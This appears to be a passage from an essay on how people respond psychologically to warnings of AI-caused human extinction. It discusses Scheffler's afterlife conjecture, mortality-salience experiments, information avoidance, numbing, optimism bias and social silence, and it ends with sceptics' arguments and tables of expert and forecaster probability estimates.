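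If that idea is right, the same warning could affect listeners in opposite ways, depending on what they already believed. Someone who admires the people who campaigned against nuclear weapons might become more willing to help, while someone who values technological progress might become more hostile to the speaker. Campaigners could not then assume that fearing death naturally makes people hostile.

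Researchers could test the first step with the word fragments that Rife and colleagues used. One group would read a warning that AI could kill everyone within ten years, and another would read an equally alarming warning about AI and unemployment. Everyone would then complete the fragments and choose whether to read more about the subject. Detecting an effect as small as the one Rife and colleagues found would require about 540 people in each group. The choice matters as much as the completed words, because a reader could complete the fragments with words about death and still want to read more.

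## One's own death and the end of everyone

People who know they will die can usually expect the world to continue without them. The woman with the pension may expect her friends to remember her, any children she has to grow old, and someone else to live in her house. She would die in either case, but if she believes a warning of near-term extinction, she can no longer expect any of these things. Extinction might therefore be harder to think about than her own death.

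### What people expect to outlive them

Robert Jay Lifton, the psychiatrist who wrote about psychic numbing, called this kind of expectation symbolic immortality and thought it made death easier to bear. People can find it in their children, their work, their nation or nature, and most losses leave some of these in place. A novelist whose books go out of print may still have grandchildren. Extinction would leave no children or nations, and no one to read the books. Of these sources, only nature might survive, depending on what killed us, though people who believe in heaven could still expect to live on there.

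A thought can be hard because it is unwelcome or because it is difficult to form. People know what a death looks like because they have been to funerals, and they can prepare for their own by writing a will. Nobody has seen human extinction, and no one would be left to carry out a will after it. But a thought that is difficult to form may also be less distressing. A woman may lie awake over a lump in her breast and then read calmly about the end of the species, because she can picture her own death but not extinction. Extinction is probably the more unwelcome thought only for someone who believes it is a real prospect and can imagine what would be lost.

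### Scheffler's two scenarios

In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler tried to work out how much people depend on others living after them. He later published the lectures in the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), with comments by four other philosophers. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death. He does not believe that people live on after their own deaths.

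In Scheffler's first thought experiment, you will live a normal lifespan, but thirty days after your death an asteroid will destroy the Earth. Scheffler thinks most of us would be dismayed, even though we wouldn't be there to see it, and many would lose interest in what we were doing. The most vulnerable projects would be those that may succeed only in the distant future and those that matter because they help many people over a long time. Cancer research fits both descriptions. He also doubts that people would be as keen to have children if those children had to die within a month of their parents. Interest in personal comfort and pleasure would seem to suffer least.

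His argument depends on a comparison with ordinary death. A cancer researcher knows she may well die before anyone finds a cure, and she cheerfully keeps working. If she would stop when she learned that everyone else was going to die too, her work depends on the survival of others in a way it does not depend on her own.

The asteroid also kills everyone she loves, which could by itself explain her dismay. So Scheffler takes a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and nobody has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, yet in the novel suicides increase, apathy spreads, and the British government opens pornography shops to keep up people's interest in sex. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about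 them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture.

Scheffler concludes that, in one respect, the arrival of strangers who do not yet exist matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love. He points out that everyone now alive will soon be dead, yet world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it. His claim mainly concerns what we need in order to go on caring about other things. It does not mean that we generally work harder for humanity's survival than for our own. He also allows that relief from severe pain, and probably friendship, would still matter in an infertile world.

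Scheffler thinks people hardly notice how much humanity's future matters to them because they take it for granted. They know they will die and are familiar with how that feels, but they have never had to face the end of humanity, so they don't know how they would react. This could explain much of the silence about extinction, even if no one is avoiding the subject. Surveys complicate his explanation a little, since most people see at least a small chance of extinction within 100 years. But someone who is 95% sure that humanity will survive the century can still plan as if it certainly will.

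### Would life really lose its point?

Susan Wolf, one of the four commentators, thinks people could recover from the news. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article *Death and the Afterlife*, she accepts that it would be disorienting at first but sees no good reason not to "snap out of it" in due course and go on creating beauty, gaining wisdom and helping each other. Scheffler had allowed for part of this objection in his lectures, where he distinguishes how people would react from whether their reaction would be justified. He finds it implausible that cancer research would keep its value in an infertile world, but he is less certain about intellectual work.

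In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman also asks how people ought to react. He imagines an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition, with no photographs allowed. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much, and it was always going to melt by dawn, so he thinks she would be wrong to value it less. He adds that most people's projects, like hers, are meant mainly for people who are already alive.

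Wolf and another commentator, Harry Frankfurt, also object that Scheffler has not found a limit to our selfishness, because if the end of humanity would ruin our ability to care about anything, each of us has a selfish reason to want humanity to continue. According to Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler replies that little depends on the word "egoism", because we would still be vulnerable to the fate of people we will never meet. The reviewer thinks the objection matters in practice, since a selfish reason of this kind might cover only the next few generations.

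The same reviewer doubts that Scheffler's comparison shows what matters more to us. Nothing could matter to us without the Big Bang, but we don't therefore care about the Big Bang more than about our families. Scheffler already answers this in his lectures, where he says that humanity's future, unlike oxygen, also matters to us for its own sake. The reviewer then proposes a fairer test. In one case, a bomb will go off in an hour and kill everyone you care about. In the other, they live out their normal lives, and a device wipes out humanity after the last of them has died. It is far from obvious that most people would choose to save humanity.

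Scheffler has most trouble with an objection named after Alvy Singer, a character in the film *Annie Hall*. At nine, Alvy stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. The objection is that Alvy would be right if the end of humanity made our activities pointless. Scheffler suggests that people need humanity to last only for a long and indefinite time after them, and that they do not know how to think about billions of years. Pressed further, he wrote "I do not claim to have a solution to the Alvy Singer problem", as Lerner (2015) notes in his review, *Death and the Afterlife*.

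The Boston Review article argues that a stronger version of Scheffler's claim leads to a regress. If a life can be worthwhile only when other worthwhile lives come after it, the last generation's lives are not worthwhile. That means their parents' lives are not worthwhile either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation. Since humanity must end some day, nobody would ever have lived a worthwhile life. The reviewer concludes that much of what makes life good, such as friendship, music and helping people in distress, does not depend on future generations for its value.

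Lerner points out that Scheffler cites no psychological research. Schubert and colleagues' survey provides some evidence. In its sterility version, fewer than half the participants found universal sterility uniquely bad, which does not suggest that losing posterity horrifies everyone. But they were judging a hypothetical disaster, and might have felt differently about their own work if they had believed it was happening. Lerner suspects that people in an infertile world would cling to the hope of a miracle rather than despair.

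Scheffler's scenarios also differ from most warnings because the people in them are certain of the outcome. Someone who accepts a 10% chance of extinction by 2040 still sees a 90% chance that humanity will survive past that date, and so has nearly as much reason as before to look for a cure for cancer. If warnings demoralize people in the way he describes, they should mainly affect those who have become almost sure that humanity will soon die out.

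### Legacy or avoidance

Thoughts of death could make people who want something to outlast them care more about later generations, since only later generations can inherit what they leave. Wade-Benzoni (2006) derived this prediction from terror management theory in *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future*. She expected reminders of death to make people more altruistic towards future generations than towards needy people alive today, because helping someone now does less to extend one's influence beyond death.

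People might instead drop the subject to relieve their anxiety. Reminders of death can provoke anxiety and harm well-being, according to a review by Jacob Juhl and Clay Routledge that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Fear of Death Prompts Leaders to Look Towards the Future*. If people respond this way, thoughts of death should make them less willing to consider what happens to later generations, at least when the news about those generations is bad.

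Both could be true at different times, since terror management theory predicts one reaction at first and another after a delay. A listener might walk out of a talk on extinction and then give generously to her old school that evening. Campaigners would still lose her support, because she would have missed the part about how to help.

As Dolan (2015) reports in *Thinking about death makes people value the future, study suggests*, Nicholas Kelley and Brandon Schmeichel reasoned that thoughts of death could also weaken concern for the future by reminding people that it is not guaranteed, which could lead them to favour today. Their own results, which concerned money, suggested instead that thinking about death makes people value the future more.

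### What the experiments found

People are usually less generous to others in the distant future than to people today. In *It's Only a Matter of Time*, Wade-Benzoni, Tost and colleagues (2012) predicted that thoughts of death would reverse this, and reported experiments in which they did. Participants donated money or divided resources between present and future people, and after a reminder of death they no longer favoured the present. In *Legacy in Mind*, Herbert says the generosity came from a wish to connect with those who will inherit the future and to live on through them. He suggests that governments could promote environmental policies partly by gently reminding citizens that they will die.

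The control group in these experiments read a newspaper article and wrote about its author's style. Writing about death is more upsetting than that, so a bad mood might account for the difference. *The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism and the Perceived Importance* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem with two control groups. Americans recruited on MTurk in August 2016 wrote about their own death, a visit to the dentist or shopping for groceries. The death and dentist groups ended up in equally bad moods, and both felt worse than the grocery group.

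Participants then filled in a mood questionnaire and spent about a minute on a word puzzle, to allow time for the delayed reaction that the theory predicts. Afterwards they said whether the current generation's needs or those of future generations should have higher priority, and rated the importance of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals from 1 to 5. The researchers sorted the goals statistically into 12 mainly social ones, such as ending poverty, and five ecological ones.

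| Writing task | Participants | Put future generations first | Social goals | Ecological goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own death | 95 | 63.2% | 3.73 | 3.81 |
| Visit to the dentist | 99 | 51.5% | 3.99 | 4.01 |
| Grocery shopping | 105 | 45.7% | 4.00 | 4.07 |

People who wrote about death put future generations first significantly more often than people who wrote about shopping (*p* = 0.013), but not significantly more often than people who wrote about the dentist (*p* = 0.10). The dentist group is the better comparison. The death group put future generations first about 12 percentage points more often than the dentist group, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 26, so thoughts of death may have had a large effect or none.

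The ratings of the goals went in the opposite direction. People who had written about death considered the social goals less important than either of the other groups did (*d* of about 0.34 compared with the dentist group). The difference from the dentist group was not significant for the ecological goals. Hu and colleagues suggest that Americans reminded of death may have clung to their own culture and rejected a global agenda. But higher ratings would also have fit the theory, as a sign of wanting to leave a legacy, so campaigners can predict little from it.

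Hu and colleagues calculated that their study had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in the 2010 meta-analysis of death reminders. Later work suggests that this average is much too high. With about 97 people in each group, a comparison would have roughly a 73% chance of detecting an effect of 0.37 standard deviations and an 18% chance of detecting one of 0.15. Since large replications have found little or no effect of the same writing task on worldview defence, neither of these papers is strong evidence for the legacy prediction. Both are even weaker evidence about extinction, because participants decided how to treat future people whose existence was not in doubt.

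The 2018 study also incidentally tested whether people avoid thinking about death. Of the 398 people who agreed to take part, 95 dropped out, all before writing anything for their task. The dropout rate was almost the same in the death group (30 of 127, or 23.6%) as in the other two groups combined (65 of 271, or 24.0%). If people were strongly averse to thinking about death, we would expect more of those asked to describe it to leave. Some may have left before they saw the task, and those who left presumably gave up their pay, so this does not rule out a mild aversion.

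### When there may be nobody to inherit

The legacy motive is unlikely to influence someone who is sure that nothing can prevent extinction, since no one would be left to benefit from her gifts or sacrifices. Thinking about the subject would give her anxiety and no way to relieve it, so she seems more likely to avoid it. She might also turn to things that do not depend on posterity, such as her friends or a religious faith. Scheffler notes that belief in a personal afterlife could reconcile people too easily to the end of life on Earth. This is consistent with Billet and colleagues' finding that Americans who expect God to end the world are less willing to support action against global risks.

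The legacy prediction is more plausible for someone who thinks people can prevent extinction. Whatever she hopes to leave behind depends on humanity surviving, so a reminder that she will die should make her care more about whether it does. Most people seem closer to this position, since they tell researchers that humanity can reduce the risk.

Even so, her wish for a legacy may lead her elsewhere. Scheffler observes that people feel connected to the future mainly through particular people, groups and traditions, and hope to be remembered. A scholarship fund can carry her name, and its students can thank her. If she helps to prevent extinction, nobody can point to the disaster she helped to avert, much less to her part in averting it. She may also doubt that one citizen can do much to prevent it. A reminder of death might therefore increase her contributions to her grandchildren's savings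 accounts more than her donations to AI safety research.

How campaigners describe the danger might matter too. *Leaving a legacy*, by Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky, reports six experiments in which people felt more guilt and responsibility towards later generations when passing on burdens than benefits. A continuing risk of extinction is a burden of this kind because our children would have to live with it, but extinction itself is not, because nobody would be left to bear it or to blame us.

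An experiment to decide between the two predictions would have to vary both the reminder of death and humanity's prospects. Half the participants would write about their own death and half about dental pain. After a delay, each would read one of three texts. The first would describe a problem that later generations will inherit, such as nuclear waste. The second would describe a danger that could end humanity around 2150 but that people can still prevent, and the third would say that nothing can stop the same danger. The researchers would have to explain afterwards that they had made this up. The date should fall after the participants' lifetimes, because a warning about 2035 would remind the dental-pain group of their own deaths too.

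Participants would then choose to read either more about the problem or something unrelated, and divide $10 between a charity working on the problem and one for people in need today. If the legacy prediction is right, those who wrote about death should give more to the charity working on the problem after reading about nuclear waste or the preventable danger, but not after reading about the unstoppable one. If avoidance is stronger, they should choose the unrelated text more often than the dental-pain group, especially when the danger is unstoppable.

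The researchers would need to show that the reminder's effect differs between texts, which takes more people than showing that it has an effect at all. If the effect is 0.37 standard deviations with one text and zero with another, they would need about 230 people in each of the six groups, or 1,400 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the larger effect is only 0.15, they would need about 8,400 in total, which is still fewer than took part in the 78-laboratory test of construal level theory.

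## Avoiding unwelcome knowledge

People can avoid an unwelcome thought in several ways, and writers on extinction often call all of them denial. Suppose the woman with the pension receives a free report on the dangers of AI. She might leave it unopened because she would rather not know, which is deliberate ignorance. She might read it but look harder for flaws than she would in a reassuring report, which is motivated reasoning. She might accept its conclusions but feel nothing, which is numbing, or be frightened but tell nobody, which is silence.

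In all four cases the person does nothing about the danger, so the cases look much the same to an observer. Telling them apart requires a different test for each.

| Response | Test |
|---|---|
| Deliberate ignorance | She says the question matters to her but declines a free answer |
| Motivated reasoning | She judges the same evidence more harshly when its conclusion is unwelcome |
| Numbing | She gives the danger a high probability in private but feels little about it |
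| Silence | She expresses much more concern anonymously than to people she knows |

The conditions in the first test come from *Cassandra's Regret* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2017). The paper excludes people who have no interest in a question or would have to pay for the answer. It also excludes people who search for information but favour whatever agrees with their views, because they are still searching.

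Motivated reasoning is harder to test, because it makes sense to doubt a surprising result more than an expected one. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tried to isolate the motive in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They told students that a strip of paper would show whether they had an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Some students had been told this meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. Students who thought they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Surprise may still explain some of this difference, since healthy students don't expect to be ill.

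### Refusing to know

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero commissioned face-to-face interviews with 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, chosen to match each country's population in age, sex, region and size of town. The table shows how many would not want to know the answer to each of five questions about bad events.

| Question | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| When will your partner die? | 89.5% | 90.5% |
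| What will your partner die of? | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| When will you die? | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| What will you die of? | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Will your new marriage end in divorce? | 86.5% | 85.8% |

Only 4% of the Germans wanted to know when they would die, and another 8% were unsure. Education made no difference once the researchers controlled for other factors. But refusing to know is not always a defence against something frightening, because people also turn down good news. About 60% of the Germans didn't want to know in advance what they were getting for Christmas, and 40% didn't want to know the sex of an unborn child.

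The researchers explain both kinds of refusal by anticipated regret. In their theory, a person imagines how much each possible answer would change how she feels now, and decides according to the answer that would change it most. For example, a 50-year-old woman might assign −50 to learning that she will die young, 0 to an average lifespan, and +20 to a long life. She declines to know because −50 is the furthest from zero. The theory leaves out probabilities, so she would decline even if an early death were very unlikely.

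It also predicts that people will be less willing to know as an event gets closer, because the possible answers matter more to them. The share who didn't want to know when their partner would die rose from 87.3% among people aged 18 to 35 to 92.3% among those over 50. If the same is true of extinction, a warning with an early date could make people less willing to listen. This evidence is weak because the researchers compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time. Also, the question most similar to one about extinction asked whether people wanted to know when they themselves would die, and there the effect of age disappeared after statistical controls.

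The interview questions were also hypothetical, since nobody could tell the participants when they would die. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero point out that parents at a Boston ultrasound clinic declined to learn their baby's sex about as often (42%) as the Germans said they would. This similarity supports the answers about pleasant surprises more than the answers about death.

Many people refused painful information after Germany opened the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, in 1991. According to *Uncertainty about paternity*, about 40% of adult East Germans believed that the Stasi had kept a file on them, but more than half of them did not read theirs. Some feared learning that a friend or relative had spied on them.

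### Whether the answer is any use

Huntington's disease gradually destroys a person's control over movement and thought, and has no cure. Each child of a parent who carries the gene has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a blood test can show with near certainty who will become ill. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016) estimated in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* that only 17.4% of British adults at 50% risk took the test between 1994 and 2014.

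Some of the other 82.6% went untested for reasons other than not wanting to know. They may have been unaware that a relative had the disease, had trouble travelling to a clinic, or worried about the financial consequences. The estimate also depends on the number of people at risk, which the researchers had to work out from how common the disease is. But many people decide against the test, and *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* lists fear of a bad result and worry about the effect on their children among their reasons.

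People seem much more willing to take genetic tests when they can act on the result. In Norway, doctors offered a test for a gene that greatly increases the risk of melanoma, a skin cancer that is often curable if found early. *Uptake of genetic counseling, genetic testing and surveillance in hereditary malignant melanoma* reports that 126 of the 128 eligible relatives took it. But these relatives had already contacted the clinic, so comparing them with all British adults at risk of Huntington's exaggerates the difference.

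*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) broadens the comparison by combining 98 datasets on more than 560,000 people. It estimates that 24% of people avoid or would probably avoid information about diabetes, compared with 29% for cancer, 32% for HIV, 40% for Huntington's and 41% for Alzheimer's. The estimates were highest for the two diseases that doctors can do least about. This order is uncertain, because the Alzheimer's estimate rests on three studies and has a confidence interval from 2% to 81%, and the intervals for diabetes and Huntington's overlap.

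Their results on individual differences are more informative. People who saw a disease as more threatening were no more likely to avoid information about it (*r* = 0.00). People who felt able to manage their health avoided it less (*r* = −0.28), and people who thought fate determined their health avoided it more (*r* = 0.20). These are only correlations, but they suggest that people avoid information about a danger more because they feel helpless than because they find the danger threatening.

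Investors also avoid looking at bad news. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied how often people logged in to their investment accounts in 2007 and 2008. The sample was 1.1 million investors, according to PR Newswire's *Expecting Bad News?* Logins fell by 9.5% after the stock market went down. People who held only bonds logged in more when stocks fell, presumably because they found looking more pleasant than stockholders did. The paper cites a smaller study by other researchers that had mixed results.

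Unlike a person with the Huntington's gene, an investor can respond to bad news by buying or selling. But people in the study logged in far more often than they traded, so they usually weren't looking in order to make a decision. Someone saving for retirement in 30 years has little reason to act on one bad day. The effect was modest, as we would expect if avoidance is strongest when people cannot use the information.

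Usefulness can't be the whole explanation, though. A smoker who learned that he would die of lung cancer might try to quit, yet the Germans and Spaniards were about as unwilling to know the cause of their death as its date. (They may have taken the question to mean that the cause was already fixed.) Emily Ho and colleagues asked 380 people about situations involving health, money and other people's opinions. The Psychologist reports that many people would avoid uncomfortable truths even when these might benefit them.

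People can also find it useful to know about something they can't prevent. Of the people in Baig and colleagues' study whose reasons for taking the Huntington's test were recorded, 70.5% wanted to reduce uncertainty and 57.7% wanted to plan their future. Only 9.6% mentioned hope of future treatment.

None of these studies asked about extinction, but they suggest that people who think nothing they do will make a difference would be the most likely to avoid a warning about it. Many people may feel this way, since they think typical citizens can do little.

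### Knowing without feeling

Campaigners and journalists also complain about people who have heard the warnings and carry on as before. The Indian Express' September 2026 editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* compares them to smokers who know the harm but keep smoking. PauseAI says that people may rationally consider the end of humanity but will not feel it. Neither offers evidence that these people believe the danger is serious, so they may be unconvinced rather than numb.

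Robert Jay Lifton developed the idea of psychic numbing from interviews with survivors of Hiroshima in 1962. They had been surrounded by the dead and dying, and many described how they soon stopped feeling anything, although they knew what was happening. Lifton thought this protected them from being overwhelmed. He later argued that people who had never seen a nuclear explosion were numb too, and could live with the bomb only because they kept their knowledge of it apart from their feelings. (Some psychologists now use the same term for scope insensitivity, which needs no such defence.)

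The evidence for the second kind of numbing is much weaker. A survivor knew that people were dying around him, so his lack of feeling needs an explanation. But an American in 1982 knew only that a nuclear war might happen, and if he thought it unlikely, he could be calm without suppressing any feelings.

The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed surveys from the 1980s in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987). She found that the typical American thought a nuclear war was not very likely and did not expect to survive one, but seldom worried about it. Most people supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, but very few did anything to bring one about. Even the march in New York in June 1982, which drew about a million people, involved less than 0.5% of the US population.

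Lifton's theory would predict these answers, but so would several others. Someone who pushes the thought of nuclear war away will tell an interviewer that she rarely thinks about it, and so will someone who has considered the risk and decided it is small, or who is busy with her children. A person who does nothing might likewise be numb, or she might expect other people to do the campaigning, or think that Moscow and Washington will ignore her. The activists in Fiske's review worried more than other people, but they were also more confident that citizens could help prevent a war. The surveys couldn't show whether that confidence had led them to act or had come from acting.

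To detect numbing, the interviewers would have had to ask the same people how likely they thought a war was, how they felt about it, and whether they thought they could do anything to prevent it. People who thought a war likely and preventable but felt nothing about it would be the most likely cases of numbing. Some of them might just have been calm by temperament, so researchers would also need to compare their feelings about nuclear war with their feelings about other dangers.

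### Optimism about one's own prospects

People may also underestimate a danger because they generally expect things to go well for them. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than others to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Since they can't all have below-average risk, he concluded that they were biased.

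Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in 2011 that unbiased people could give the same answers. Suppose 5% of a class will get a disease and every student knows who will. The average risk is 5%, so the healthy 95% are right to say their risk is below average. If they answer −1 on a scale from −3 to +3 and the others answer +3, the class averages −0.8, which looks like optimism although nobody has made a mistake. Real students know much less, but many have some relevant information, such as whether a disease runs in their family.

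Tali Sharot and her colleagues tried another method in 2011. They asked people to estimate their own risk of misfortunes such as robbery, showed them how often these happen to people like them, and asked them to estimate again. People changed their estimates more when the news was good. Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and others replied in 2016 that this method can make even simulated people who update their beliefs correctly look biased. Sharot and Neil Garrett then ran further tests and reported that the bias remained, and the question is still open.

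The Huntington's research avoids some of these problems, because doctors can estimate a person's risk from early signs of the disease. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, found that people who had not taken the genetic test were optimistic about their health and made plans, such as for retirement, as if they did not have the gene. According to the World Bank's summary of the study, even people with a more than 90% chance of having the disease did this. Among people with unmistakable signs of the disease, 11% thought they had no chance of carrying the gene, and the average estimate of that chance was 52%.

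Oster and colleagues suggest that people partly choose beliefs they can live with, and avoid the test to keep them. But in their study, people at higher risk were more likely to take the test, so a greater chance of bad news does not simply deter people. The disease itself might cause some of the false optimism, since Huntington's can damage a person's awareness of her own symptoms. A reply to the study, *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, takes its title from this possibility. If so, patients' false beliefs would be weak evidence of how healthy people respond to a warning about AI.

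It's also unclear how optimism about one's own prospects would apply to extinction. A student may believe she is less likely than her classmates to get cancer, but extinction would kill them all, so she can't coherently believe her own risk of dying in it is lower. She would have to be too optimistic about humanity as a whole, which is hard to show when nobody knows the true risk. The median estimate in Coleman and colleagues' first American survey was close to that of specialists in extinction risk, so it doesn't suggest unusual optimism.

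### Silence

People who worry about extinction may hide their concern to avoid ridicule. The AI researcher Jeff Clune, whom PauseAI quotes, recalled that "it was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". PauseAI also says that people laughed when the subject first came up at a White House press briefing. The silence of worried people can then mislead others, as in the smoke experiment.

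People can badly misjudge each other's views, as they do on climate change. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber surveyed 6,119 Americans for *Americans Experience a False Social Reality* (2022). Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major policies against climate change, but participants guessed on average that only 37% to 43% did. Most also underestimated how many others were concerned about the climate.

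Such mistakes can make people less willing to speak. In *Climate of Silence* (2016), Geiger and Janet Swim reported that students who were worried about climate change were less willing to discuss it if they wrongly believed that other students were not worried. They expected that speaking up would make them seem less competent. These students had looked at the evidence and were already concerned, so trying to frighten them further would have been pointless.

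Something similar may be happening with AI. Most Americans in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but the published results don't show how many people they thought would agree with them. If they greatly underestimated that number, telling them the result might make them more willing to talk about the risk.

Fear of what others think may also stop people from seeking information. Perceived stigma was the strongest predictor of avoiding medical information in Offer and colleagues' review (*r* = 0.36), though only three studies measured it. An academic who expects colleagues to laugh at her for worrying about AI has a similar reason not to read about it.

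### When not looking is reasonable

Psychologists often treat avoiding information as a fault. Hicks et al. (2024), in *Information avoidance*, trace this view partly to a Western assumption that people should want information. Clinicians may wrongly conclude that a patient is in denial when she is only trying to cope, according to *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child*. Oster suggested that people who decline the Huntington's test may be better off not knowing (CNN, 2016).

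Whether information is worth reading depends on how much it would hurt and how likely it is to change what a person does. Suppose the woman with the pension expects the report on AI to give her a bad week, which she would pay $500 to avoid. She also sees a 10% chance that it will lead her to a decision worth $10,000. Her expected gain is $1,000, which is more than $500, so she should read it. If the chance is only 2%, her expected gain is $200, and she can reasonably leave the report unread.

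By the same reasoning, she has less reason to read a tenth report than a first. Once she has decided what to do, more warnings will mostly upset her and might lead to worse decisions. Sicherman and colleagues found that investors who paid less attention when markets fell also traded less then, which may have kept them from overreacting.

This calculation has two weaknesses as an excuse for not reading a report. A person can't know that a report is useless without some idea of what it contains, so someone who has never looked into the subject may be wrong to assume that nothing can be done. The calculation also counts only her own gains and losses. If reading the report might lead her to help protect others, she has a reason to read it even if she would be happier not knowing.

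Neither consideration obliges a private citizen to read much. People with more power have less excuse for ignorance, because they can change what happens. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero describe another motive for ignorance, to gain an advantage or escape blame, and cite an analysis of how wilful blindness helped bankers and policymakers ignore the risks they were taking. An executive who decides not to test a new AI system for dangerous abilities may also sleep better, but he has the power to delay its release.

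## Resistance or reasoned doubt

Some people study the warnings carefully and still reject them. The campaigners' argument depends on two premises, that the evidence warrants taking near-term extinction seriously and that people who give it less weight do so because of psychological defences or distorted thinking. Forecasters' views are a good test of both premises, because researchers have paid forecasters to study the danger and debate it with people who disagree.

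### When a motive counts against a belief

A man may believe that flying is safe because he can't bear to give up his holidays abroad. That is a bad reason, but flying is still safe. The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because of how someone came to hold it.

A motive can still lower our trust in someone's opinion. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious, and then an expert dismisses it. If experts like her dismiss 90% of minor dangers and 40% of serious ones, we should lower our estimate to 10% by Bayes' rule. Now suppose we learn that she can't bear the subject and would have dismissed the danger whether or not it was serious. Her dismissal is then no evidence either way, so we should return to 20%, but we have no reason to go higher. Campaigners who proved that all their critics were in denial would still have to show that the danger is real.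 Likewise, if someone would have expected doom whatever the evidence, their opinion adds nothing to the case for it.

Few people are completely closed to evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which believers in conspiracy theories each discussed the evidence with an AI system, and their belief fell substantially and durably. Psychologists had often assumed that such theories meet emotional needs and that believers therefore ignore the facts. A person's motive for holding an opinion is usually a reason to give it somewhat less weight, but seldom a reason to ignore it.

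### The sceptic's reasons

Sceptics can point to a long record of failed predictions. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist, said in 1960 that unless countries restricted nuclear weapons, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years through accident or madness. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Predictions about AI have failed too. In 1965, Herbert Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A listener who can't judge the technical arguments may reasonably treat the latest warning as one more of these.

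But the record doesn't justify ignoring the warning. If something has never happened in *n* tries, Laplace's rule of succession estimates its chance of happening on the next try as 1/(*n* + 2). After 50 failed predictions, the next would have a 1 in 52 chance of being right, or about 2%, which is high for a risk of human extinction. The record also could never include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. This doesn't excuse Snow or Ehrlich, who predicted disasters that would have left survivors. Experts have also been wrong when they were reassuring. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, twelve years before Hiroshima.

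Another reason for doubt is that the argument about AI has many steps. Developers have to build systems far more capable than people, the systems have to acquire goals that conflict with ours, we have to fail to stop them, and they have to be able to kill everyone. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of all four is about 6%. At 20% each, it is 0.16%.

This calculation is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. A system clever enough to escape its developers' control would probably also be better at killing people, so the last step may be much more likely than it looks by itself. Survival can also require many steps. If it depended on four safeguards all working, each with an 80% chance, humanity would have only a 41% chance of surviving. Neither calculation is reliable until someone shows that its steps are necessary.

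People may also distrust the messengers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as seeing a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization. A sceptic may hear this as an advertisement for how powerful his products are. Many safety researchers also depend on donors who fear the danger. But AI companies have a more obvious interest in customers and regulators thinking their products are safe. Bengio, who told the public in 2023 that he saw a 20% chance of catastrophe, had decades of his own work to defend. Both sides have interests that are a good reason to check their claims, but pointing out those interests doesn't replace checking.

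### How far the estimates differ

Perhaps the strongest reason for doubt is that experts disagree so much. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. In the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no date, and a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

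Surveys are more informative than a list of individuals, but they ask different questions. The table shows the median answers from three surveys. Hadshar describes the 2022 forecasting tournament, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the result of the 2023 survey, and the 2026 figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

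| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Domain experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
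| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The older rows are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has improved so much since. The panel's near-term numbers are much lower than those for the century. For 2030, its median expert gave 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, and extinction would have to be less likely than that. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that even the slow-progress scenario describes something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people.

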